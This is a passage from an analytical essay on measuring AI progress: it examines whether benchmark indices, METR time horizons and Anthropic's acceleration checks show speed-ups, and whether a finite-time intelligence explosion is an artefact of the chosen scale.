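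In this model, a series of technologies that each level off can together look exponential. In a simplified version, Ge and colleagues multiply several identical sigmoids that start one after another. The product of three sigmoids at first grows three times as fast as a single one, then twice as fast once the first has levelled off, then equally fast, and finally not at all. Its growth rate only falls, so this version can't produce the faster doubling that METR found after 2024. The fitted version can, because it adds reasoning as a new factor partway through.

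On that account, progress depends on whether developers keep finding new technologies, which a curve through past results can't show. So far, new technologies or improvements in reasoning itself have kept the trend going. Faisal reports, citing Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update, that the exponential trend has not broken and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

### Whether the tests bent the curves

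The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon both start rising faster in 2024. The two measures appear to confirm each other independently, but a change in the tests could also explain both accelerations, according to an essay that found no good y-axis for AI capability.

Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, and most tested mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning, the skills in which reasoning models improved most. An index that combines all available benchmarks would therefore have shifted towards the strengths of these models just as they arrived.

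METR's task set also combines two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single actions that take a person seconds, such as choosing the right file, and most of the rest are longer pieces of work. If a long task consists of 50 actions and fails if any of them fails, a model that gets each action right 98 percent of the time completes the task 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Raising its success rate per action by one point, to 99 percent, raises its completion rate to 61 percent. Steady progress would therefore appear to speed up when models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. METR's results do show a speed-up at about that point, when the best models were completing a quarter of the tasks.

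The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises with task length, is a related reason for caution. The best models crossed most of it in 2024, as the time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 for o1, so a modest gain in ability could have produced much of that year's jump. The flat stretch would not explain why the horizon kept doubling quickly afterwards, on longer tasks where difficulty rises with length again.

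Newer benchmarks in the index have slopes about one and a half times as steep as older ones. If this exaggerated recent gains in the same proportion, Ho and colleagues' ratio of 1.95 would shrink to roughly 1.3. Lord's correction would instead raise it to roughly 2.9. Progress speeds up in both cases, but noise could easily explain the smaller speedup.

Epoch AI checked its result against a set of mathematics benchmarks, its own version of the time horizon, and the WeirdML benchmark. The mathematics set and the time horizon showed the same speed-up in 2024, but WeirdML did not.

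These checks support Epoch AI less than the count of two out of three suggests. The mathematics set combines an older benchmark that separates models less sharply with several newer ones, so it could have the same fault as the full index. The time horizon has a similar weakness where its short tasks join its long ones. WeirdML is the only one of the three that consists of a single test throughout, which makes it the best suited to ruling out a change in the mix. But a single benchmark is noisy, and WeirdML's tasks may reward reasoning less. Researchers could get better evidence by running models from 2022 to 2026 on one fixed set of short tasks and one fixed set of long ones. If both sets showed a bend in the same months, a change in the mix could not be the cause.

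### A slope in a safety assessment

Anthropic had to interpret a bend of this kind in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning sign, so it checked whether its own progress had sped up and reported the result in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. It used Epoch AI's method but included internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with the public index.

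Anthropic fitted one line to its models up to a chosen date and another to those after it. The result depended on the date.

| Bend placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The company's ratio is just under 2 with one choice and far above 2 with the other. The larger ratio depends mainly on the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which came out 61 days apart. At 67.4 points a year, the line rises about 11 points in that time. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the slope would have been about half as steep and the ratio about 2.1. The announcement date alone can therefore double the measured acceleration.

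Anthropic credited the jump to its human researchers rather than to AI, though it gave no details. In an informal poll, its staff had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed, estimating that a genuine fourfold speed-up of research labour would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. These estimates of how labour affects progress differ too much for the poll to show what caused the jump.

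Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was almost exactly on the old trend. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 put it 1.0 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line, or about five months ahead of it. This suggested that Mythos Preview was a single unusual model rather than part of a faster trend. However, the Opus 4.7 result could not affect the ratio of slopes, because Anthropic calculated that ratio only from models that set a new record, and Opus 4.7 did not.

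Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) expresses a similar jump as a length of time. On an index built from about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Months are easier to interpret than points, but they still depend on the scale. To estimate when a model on the trend would have matched Mythos Preview, Epoch AI had to extend a straight line, and the trend is straight only on its index. Once several other developers have passed the same level, anyone can count the months directly.

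Later estimates made a single jump less likely. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the card for Haiku 5.5. METR then examined Anthropic's internal records between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that progress on Anthropic's index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was a speed-up of about 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

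METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. With public models alone, as thezvi notes, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a step up and that progress had the same slope before and after it. With the unreleased models included, the slope after Mythos Preview is too steep for that argument.

METR's conclusion about the cause also differed from the one Anthropic had reached in April. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, with wide uncertainty. It gave little weight to staff polls, which by October put individual gains as high as 12-fold. Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying this evidence could help other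 developers advance faster.

METR says its figure may be wrong because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Time horizons offer a rough comparison. By Ho and colleagues' formula, progress 1.9 times as fast should cut the doubling time almost in half. The doubling time did not fall from the 89 days measured in January, and METR's November update puts it at 3.6 months (about 110 days). But the November figure covers public models from several developers over a longer period, so it could miss a recent change inside one company.

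Naam found that the horizon at OpenAI, at 80 percent success, grew more slowly than METR's trend from June to October 2026. This is a reason for caution about treating Anthropic's index as a measure of useful research, but it doesn't contradict METR's finding, because it concerns another company and a different kind of task.

METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so the speed-up at Anthropic would be a second bend after the one Ho and colleagues found. Two bends are closer than one to what the singularity hypothesis predicts. If both ratios are right and the two indices are comparable, progress in 2026 was about 3.7 times as fast as before April 2024. Rescaling the index to make that history a straight line would mean counting a point at today's frontier as about a quarter of a point at GPT-4's level. Changing the link function can alter a step by that much near a benchmark's ceiling,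 but not in the middle of its range.

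## Whether runaway growth can be an artefact of the scale

The two speed-ups since 2024 fall well short of what some versions of the singularity hypothesis predict. In Bostrom's model, intelligence becomes infinite in month 18. Relabelling the scale can turn an exponential curve into a straight line, but it can create or remove an infinity only if one scale has a finite number where the other has infinity.

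### The growth equation on different scales

Models of self-improvement often use the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the level of some measure, k is a positive constant, and r describes how strongly progress feeds on itself. Doubling the level multiplies the speed of progress by 2^r. If r is below 1, the speed less than doubles, so the growth rate falls as A rises. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with the level, and A exceeds every finite value before a fixed date. This is a finite-time singularity. Starting from a level A₀, the date is

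t* = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1))

In the next table, every history starts at a level of 1 with a growth rate of 10 percent a year.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Level becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.4 years | 8.5 years | 9.8 years | Never |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 6.5 years | 5.6 years | 4.9 years | After 50 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | After 10 years |

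When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Infinitely many doublings can then fit into a finite period, just as the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1.

Now suppose another researcher measures the same systems by B = A^p, where p is positive. By the chain rule,

dB/dt = pA^(p−1) · dA/dt = pkA^(p−1+r)

and since A = B^(1/p), this becomes

dB/dt = pk · B^(1 + (r−1)/p)

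The equation has the same form, but the exponent has changed from r to 1 + (r − 1)/p.

| Exponent for A | Exponent for √A | Exponent for A² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Changing the scale therefore changes the size of the exponent, but not whether it is above or below 1, or the date of the singularity. This means a larger exponent need not imply a more explosive history. For example, taking the square root raises the exponent from 1.2 to 1.4 but also halves the initial growth rate, so the level still becomes infinite after 50 years.

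The same thing happens in Tadepalli's model. In the long run, its level of technology, A, follows the growth equation with an exponent of 1 + β(R − 1). Here R is the return to research effort in doublings of efficiency (if efficiency is the bottleneck), and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. R comes from observed growth rates, but relabelling the level of technology as A^p divides β by p. Tadepalli's central estimate for R, 1.07, therefore implies runaway growth for every choice of p but doesn't determine the exponent.

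Raising a measure to a power leaves its zero unchanged, but an interval scale also allows adding a constant, which can move a measured exponent from one side of 1 to the other. Suppose the true exponent is 0.8 and the level is 100. A 1 percent rise in the level, from 100 to 101, raises the speed of progress by 0.8 percent. If we add 50 to every value, the same step goes from 150 to 151, a rise of only 0.67 percent. The speed still rises by 0.8 percent, so the measured exponent is now 1.2. The effect disappears at very high levels, where 50 is negligible, but researchers have to work with the levels AI has already reached.

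This is a problem for the test that Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. They want operators to look for runaway growth by measuring this exponent in records of benchmark performance, and they claim that shifting the scale does not affect the exponent. As the example shows, that is true only in the long run. Their standard scale also sets capability to zero at a reference date, and percentage rises from zero are undefined.

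### Infinity survives a logarithm

Taking the logarithm turns exponential growth into linear growth, but if A goes to infinity at a fixed date, so does ln A. The next table shows the r = 2 history from the first table.

| Year | A | ln A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 9.999 | 10,000 | 9.2 |

The logarithm rises far less than A, but it too passes every finite number before year 10.

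Ord gives a more general version of this result. Let the speed of progress be any positive function of the level, f(A). Crossing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

There is a singularity if this total time is finite. Relabelling the scale doesn't change how long each step takes, so it can change the total only if the new scale ends at a different level of intelligence.

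Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either one grows without bound, the other does too. If there is a finite-time singularity on one measure, there is also one on every similar measure. We therefore don't have to choose between Elo points and odds, or between a capability index and its exponential, before asking whether a model of self-improvement leads to a finite-time singularity.

Super-exponential growth has no such protection. Suppose A starts at 2 and is squared every year.

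| Year | A | Growth rate of A | log₂ A | log₂ (log₂ A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 300% | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 256 | 1,500% | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 25,500% | 16 | 4 |

Growth is super-exponential when measured by A, exponential when measured by the logarithm of A, and linear when measured by the logarithm of that logarithm. None of the three measures becomes infinite at a finite date, and similar measures must match in this respect.

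This history follows the equation dA/dt = kA ln A, which gives growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. Ord finds the equation plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, for instance because they learn a little from each other's work. A rising growth rate therefore does not by itself show that growth will reach infinity in a finite time, even on a scale that everyone accepts.

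### When infinity means a perfect score

One measure can show a singularity while another does not, if the second has a maximum. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe a machine's reliability. Suppose an AI system processes insurance claims, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a year.

| Year | Claims handled correctly | Average number of claims per failure |
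|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 20 |
| 1 | 96% | 25 |
| 2 | 97% | 33 |
| 3 | 98% | 50 |
| 4 | 99% | 100 |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column follows the growth equation with r = 2 and becomes infinite in year 5. The middle column rises in a straight line and reaches 100 percent. Perfect reliability is rare but possible, and the only property of the system that becomes infinite is the number of claims between failures.

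Ord compares this with a *coordinate singularity* in physics, an infinity that comes from how physicists label points in space and time. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, the boundary that nothing inside can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates removes this singularity but not the one at the centre. They could tell the difference because some quantities, such as certain measures of curvature, have the same value in all coordinates, and these stay finite at the horizon.

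Researchers have not agreed on a quantity that would show whether runaway growth in machine intelligence is an artefact of the scale. Any measure A that runs to infinity can be replaced by A/(A + 1), which only approaches 1, so the mathematics alone can't show which infinities are artefacts. Anyone who thinks a singularity is more than an artefact needs a reason to prefer the scale on which it appears, such as that the scale counts the AI systems doing research.

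The scale that Jafari and colleagues recommend has a maximum. They measure capability by the logarithm of a model's loss divided by its irreducible loss, with the sign reversed so that a lower loss gives a higher value. If a model starts with a loss of 2.69 and its irreducible loss is 1.69, capability can rise by at most ln(2.69/1.69), or 0.46. Their main definition of a singularity is that capability becomes infinite, which can't happen on this scale. They also count infinite speed at a finite level of capability as a singularity, and that remains possible. Subtracting the irreducible loss before taking the logarithm, instead of dividing by it, would give a measure with no maximum.

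METR's time horizon is similar to the number of claims per failure. In Ord's constant-hazard model, a system with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours has a 93.3 percent chance of getting through any given hour of work without failing. A horizon of 100 hours corresponds to 99.3 percent, one of 1,000 hours to 99.93 percent, and an infinite one to 100 percent. If a forecaster fits a curve to METR's data and it reaches infinity in 2029, they are predicting that AI will be perfectly reliable at those kinds of task by then, however long the tasks are.

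According to Ord, a system with an infinite horizon might still be unable to learn continually, learn from a few examples or think creatively. Other systems could surpass it by solving harder problems or by using far less compute. This is right if very long tasks resemble the ones METR uses, which are mostly software jobs that a program can mark. But a system that never failed at any computer task could also complete a ten-year project to design a better AI, which would seem to require most of the abilities Ord lists. An infinite horizon would therefore mean much more if METR's tasks covered all the work people do.

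### What a finite record can show

Ord's result concerns what happens as the intelligence in a model approaches infinity, and he isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinite intelligence. Intelligence may have a maximum, or progress may stop earlier because of limits on hardware, algorithms or training data. In either case, the model must stop working by the date it gives for the singularity. Before then, it may still describe a large rise in capability better than an exponential would, but relabelling the scale can change the shape of growth over this finite period.

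Researchers also can't tell from a finite stretch of growth whether the level, A, will reach infinity in finite time. Suppose they measure the exponent when A is 1,000. If the speed of growth is proportional to A^1.1, they will find an exponent of 1.10, and the level will reach infinity at a fixed date. If the speed is proportional to A ln A, they will find a higher exponent, 1.14, but the level will never reach infinity. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, though he would still treat an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion.

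World population shows that a finite record can mislead even when nobody disputes the scale. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted the growth equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The exponent was about 2, the typical error was 7 percent, and the fitted curve reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

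The equation worked well for several decades after that. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the equation's prediction in 1994. The equation gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. By the date the paper predicted, the global birth rate was slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

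Even researchers who had 40 more years of data could not determine the date from the curve. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) describes Johansen and Sornette's analysis of population figures up to 2000. They tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the year of the singularity and obtained r values of about 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. The data were too scattered for such small differences to show which year was right. METR's record of AI time horizons covers seven years, and its units are much less certain than a count of people.

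One quantity in Ord's analysis, the duration of each round of improvement, avoids the scale problem. A round might run from the completion of one AI system to the completion of the successor it helps to build. Developers can time it in days, and relabelling the systems' levels doesn't change their completion dates. Ord proves that improvement in separate rounds produces a singularity only if the rounds get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. For example, rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on would take four years in total. If no round can take less than a week, there is no singularity on any scale that gives every system a finite number, however large the gains are. Doubling times, by contrast, depend on the scale. Developers would still have to specify which kind of round they are timing, since an AI system might redesign the software around a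 model in seconds, while a new way of making chips can take decades.

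## Stating the singularity hypothesis without a scale of intelligence

Several writers have tried to restate the whole singularity hypothesis so that, like the timing of rounds, it needs no scale of intelligence. They replace amounts of intelligence with particular abilities, dates, economic output or years of research.

### A capacity that amplifies itself

Chalmers gives the most general restatement, under the heading "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. For example, G might be programming ability, and H some kind of reasoning that people care about. His argument has two premises:

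1. G is self-amplifying, starting from us.
2. A large enough increase in G brings any given level of H.

He concludes that machines will eventually far exceed people in both capacities, unless a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop prevents it.

Chalmers gives each system a positive number for G, with higher numbers for systems that have more of the capacity. He calls G self-amplifying if we can create a machine with more G than we have and design ability keeps pace with G. The second condition means that if one machine has 10 percent more G than another, the best machine it can design must have at least 10 percent more G than the best one the other can design. If the first machine we create has δ times our level of G, then after n generations G can be at least δⁿ times our level. With a δ of 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations.

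The restatement does not require a single general intelligence, but its percentages still require a scale with a true zero. Chalmers concedes that his original argument also depends on the scale, and that if it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence.

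Relabelling can also make a false premise true. Suppose a perfect machine would score 1 on some test, and each machine can design a successor whose score is halfway between its own and 1.

| Machine | Score | Successor's score as a multiple | 1/(1 − score) | Successor's value as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.07 | 8 | 2 |
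| 4 | 0.938 | 1.03 | 16 | 2 |

The first premise is false if G is the score itself, because better machines improve on themselves by ever smaller percentages. It is true if G is 1/(1 − score), which doubles every time. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to the original argument that a series of shrinking improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions require every improvement to be at least some fixed size. In this example, the improvements meet that requirement only on the second scale, because they shrink on the first.

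The second premise limits what relabelling can achieve. Suppose H is the number of open mathematical problems a machine can solve in a year, and even a machine with a perfect score on the test could solve only 50. Then setting G to 1/(1 − score) makes the first premise true but the second false, since no value of G brings H to 51. No other relabelling of G would make both premises true, because together they imply that H can exceed any number.

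We can therefore remove the labels for G and ask whether a chain of machines, each designed by the one before, would eventually reach a stated level of H. The answer doesn't depend on the scale for G. But the proportionality requirement was supposed to give us a reason to expect the chain to continue, and without it the restatement gives little reason to predict an explosion.

Chalmers offers some evidence for proportionality. He suggests that Alan Turing was only relatively slightly better at design than an average person, but that this made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that Turing's lead over an average person was small, or that the machines he designed had any design ability. The disagreement about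 Turing's lead is partly about scale, since neither philosopher has a way to compare a gap between two people with a gap between two machines.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody. If we could train a teacher better than any existing one, they could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 percent better need not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. The same doubt applies to machines until someone shows that designing them differs from training teachers.

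The restatement also contains no dates, so 49 generations could take a week or a thousand years. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that three IQ points a decade add up to only 90 points in 300 years. He considers the explosion distinctive because of its timing, so one could try stating the hypothesis in terms of time alone.

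### Milestones and the time between them

Bostrom classifies takeoffs, the transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence, by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Thorstad reports that Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is highly likely.

Such a duration is independent of scale only if both its endpoints are identified by what machines can do. This is easier for the starting point. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition doesn't require weighting the tasks, because machines must surpass human workers at all of them.

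The endpoint is harder to define, and Chalmers's comparison with mice would bring back at least an interval scale. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to be "vastly better" than humans within a given time after high-level machine intelligence. The median answer for two years was 10 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For thirty years it was 50 percent in 2016 and 60 percent in the two later surveys. Two researchers who expected the same machines could have given different answers because they disagreed about what counts as vastly better.

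Forecasts of milestones that need no scale still depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from how respondents understood the questions.

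One could define the endpoint by how many people, working for how long, it would take to match a machine's work. For example, superintelligence might begin when a machine can complete in a day any research project that would take a hundred specialists ten years. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. That comparison is in working time, but he also compares the being's superiority to that of a human over a dog, which has no unit. Nor can this definition measure how far a machine surpasses people on a problem that no number of them could ever solve.

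Other forecasters avoid the question of superintelligence by ending the takeoff at human level. Tom Davidson has measured it as the time between AI being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and being able to do all of them. The starting date depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose AI masters office work in year 0, research in year 3 and management in year 5. If office work counts for 30 percent, AI passes the 20 percent mark in year 0 and the takeoff lasts five years. If office work counts for 10 percent and research for 50, AI passes the mark in year 3 and the takeoff lasts two years. The takeoff ends in year 5 under both weightings, since 100 percent means every task on the list.

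The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a longer sequence of milestones, including AI that outperforms the best human programmers, then the best AI researchers, and finally people in general. The early milestones are easier to test because they concern particular jobs. But a test can stop being useful before AI reaches the milestone. For example, one milestone in Anthropic's safety policy is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model passed nearly all the thresholds in the company's automated research tasks, as earlier models had, so Anthropic could no longer use these tasks to show that the model fell short of the milestone.

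Anthropic also polled 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of qualifying after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It based this mainly on its experience of using the model at work, which it admitted was hard to explain to outsiders. A milestone that doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence can therefore still require a contestable judgement about when a machine has reached it.

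Milestones are enough to state the claim that machines will soon surpass people, but not the claim that their progress will accelerate, because a shorter interval between two milestones may only mean that less progress was needed to get from one to the next.

### Doublings of world output

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses world economic output instead. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes first. At 3 percent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be a drastic change.

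A slow takeoff, by Christiano's test, is compatible with the accelerating growth that the singularity hypothesis predicts. Suppose each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before: eight years, then four, two, one, and so on. This is hyperbolic growth, which leads to a finite-time singularity. It still counts as a slow takeoff because a four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling.

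Relabelling intelligence does not change this result, but changing the prices used to add up output might. The result is probably less sensitive to prices than an exact growth rate, because the two doublings differ so much in speed. The test's main disadvantage is that economists can apply it only after output has doubled, and a laboratory might have developed a superintelligent machine by then.

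### Years of progress in a year

Another approach is to measure how much AI speeds up its own development. The research organisation Forethought asks how many years of AI progress could be compressed into one. Similarly, besides its threshold about replacing researchers, Anthropic's policy has one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling, "for reasons related to the automation of AI R&D". Anthropic describes this more loosely as "compressing two years of AI R&D progress into one".

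"Two years of progress" can mean two things. One is as much progress as developers made in some earlier two-year period. Suppose developers took a year to get from system B to system C without AI, then a year to get from C to D with AI's help. The next table shows how long the step from C to D would have taken at the previous year's speed.

| Scale | B | C | D | Gain from B to C | Gain from C to D | Years needed at the earlier speed |
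|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2^x | 4 | 8 | 32 | 4 | 24 | 6 |
| ln x | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 1.3 |

The developers made two years of progress in one on the first scale, six on the second and 1.3 on the third.

"Two years of progress" might instead mean that people working without AI would have needed two years to get from C to D. This version doesn't depend on the scale, because it compares two times for the same step. But nobody has observed how long people would have taken alone, because developers were already using AI by the time they reached D. To estimate that time, a forecaster might extend the developers' earlier trend, but this requires choosing a scale, so the table applies again.

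Anthropic clearly intends the comparison with people working alone, because it wants to separate AI's contribution from the effects of more staff, better tools and more computing power. It uses its capability index as a first check, reasoning that if the index shows no acceleration, the company can be reasonably sure that AI is not causing any.

This check could miss the effect it is meant to detect. Suppose research gets harder, so that a step that used to take people one year would now take them two without AI. If AI halves that time, the step still takes a year. The index would show steady progress, even though AI had doubled the pace people would have managed alone.

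The timing also makes the comparison difficult. Anthropic points out that the speed of progress up to Mythos Preview can reflect help only from earlier models, but the threshold is about what Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors. A full comparison would require knowing how long people alone would take to build models that do not exist yet.

Anthropic used some evidence that didn't depend on the index. It interviewed the researchers it credited with the advances, and they confirmed that they had made those advances without significant help from AI. It also followed up several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Such interviews address the right question, but researchers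 may find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI.

An experiment would be better. A company could randomly assign research projects to teams with and without AI and time how long they took to reach the same target, which would not require a scale of intelligence. But the experiment would cover only targets within reach of both teams, and the teams without AI would still benefit from knowledge that AI had helped to produce. It could show that AI speeds up today's research, but not how much AI will speed up the research that leads to superintelligence.

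Grace and colleagues also asked survey respondents to judge an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent thought the argument about as likely to be right as wrong. The median probability given for explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence was 20 percent, twice the figure for "vastly better" AI. "Ten times as fast" can be read in the same two ways as "two years of progress", so respondents may have had different comparisons in mind.

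### The burden of proof

Replacing the scale also affects the case against the singularity hypothesis. Thorstad acknowledges that advocates may be able to do without the concept of general intelligence, but he mainly disputes their assumptions about growth. He considers sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low probability before we look at the evidence, so advocates would need extraordinary evidence to support it.

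This premise depends on a scale of intelligence as much as the hypothesis does. Thorstad counts linear growth among the familiar kinds, so if the shape of the curve made a forecast extraordinary, an advocate could make the same forecast ordinary by changing the numbers assigned to the machines. The forecast's probability must instead depend on which machines are predicted and when they arrive.

The lack of a scale of intelligence affects Thorstad's other reasons for doubt to different degrees. He argues that good ideas become harder to find. For example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Drugs can be counted, but showing that gains in intelligence are also becoming more expensive would require knowing that the later gains are no larger than the earlier ones. His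 argument that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear improvements in performance has the same weakness, as the chess example showed.

His points about bottlenecks and physical limits are stronger. Processes that can't be sped up limit an algorithm, just as the remaining human tasks limit research in Tadepalli's model. Mining materials, building factories and supplying energy also take time. These obstacles could lengthen the time between two milestones, whichever scale of intelligence is used.

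Some arguments for the singularity hypothesis also depend on a scale of intelligence. Bostrom calculates the speed at which a system's intelligence rises by dividing the effort applied to improving it by its *recalcitrance*, the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. He supposes that AI doubles in capacity every 18 months under constant effort, which implies that recalcitrance halves with each doubling. If this continued while AI supplied more and more of the effort, growth would be hyperbolic. Thorstad replies that the research effort needed to keep doubling hardware capacity rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that intelligence has not risen in step with hardware. But even if Bostrom were right about the history, whether recalcitrance fell would depend partly on the choice of scale, because it would be constant on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is a step of the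 same size.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still reasonably reply that each version of the hypothesis needs its own evidence. A forecast that AI will go from human level to completing a thousand person-years of research in a day, within two years, is a specific claim about the world. It needs evidence whether or not anyone calls it extraordinary. Advocates can't support it by pointing to a smooth curve that rises ever faster if the curve's shape depends on the scale.

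| Version | What replaces the scale | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-amplifying capacity | A chain of machines that reaches a stated ability | Machines that design better designers over several generations |
| Time between milestones | A test for each milestone | Reasons to think that none of the steps between them takes long |
| World output | Market prices | Output growth that rises far above 3 percent a year because of AI |
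| Years of progress in a year | An estimate of how long people would take alone | Timed comparisons of research with and without AI |

This reply is right about long extrapolations, but advocates can still use curves for short ones. If a straight line through the logarithm of the time horizon has correctly predicted the horizons of new models for several years, it is evidence about when the next models will complete longer tasks. The forecaster needn't assume that the logarithm measures intelligence. The evidence is much weaker for machines far beyond any tested so far, because curves that fit the existing models equally well can give very different dates.

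Sceptics also bear some of the burden of proof. Thorstad recommends assigning the singularity hypothesis a low probability, which goes further than withholding judgement. If a two-year takeoff has a low probability, then there is a high probability that the transition takes longer or never happens. This is easier to believe because it covers many more possible futures, but it still requires evidence about how long the steps would take. The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching human level. That is weak evidence, since only 15 percent of the people contacted took part and expertise in AI doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting. But a claim that starts at 10 percent does not need extraordinary evidence to become more likely than not. Evidence about ten times as probable if the claim is true as if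 it is false would be enough.
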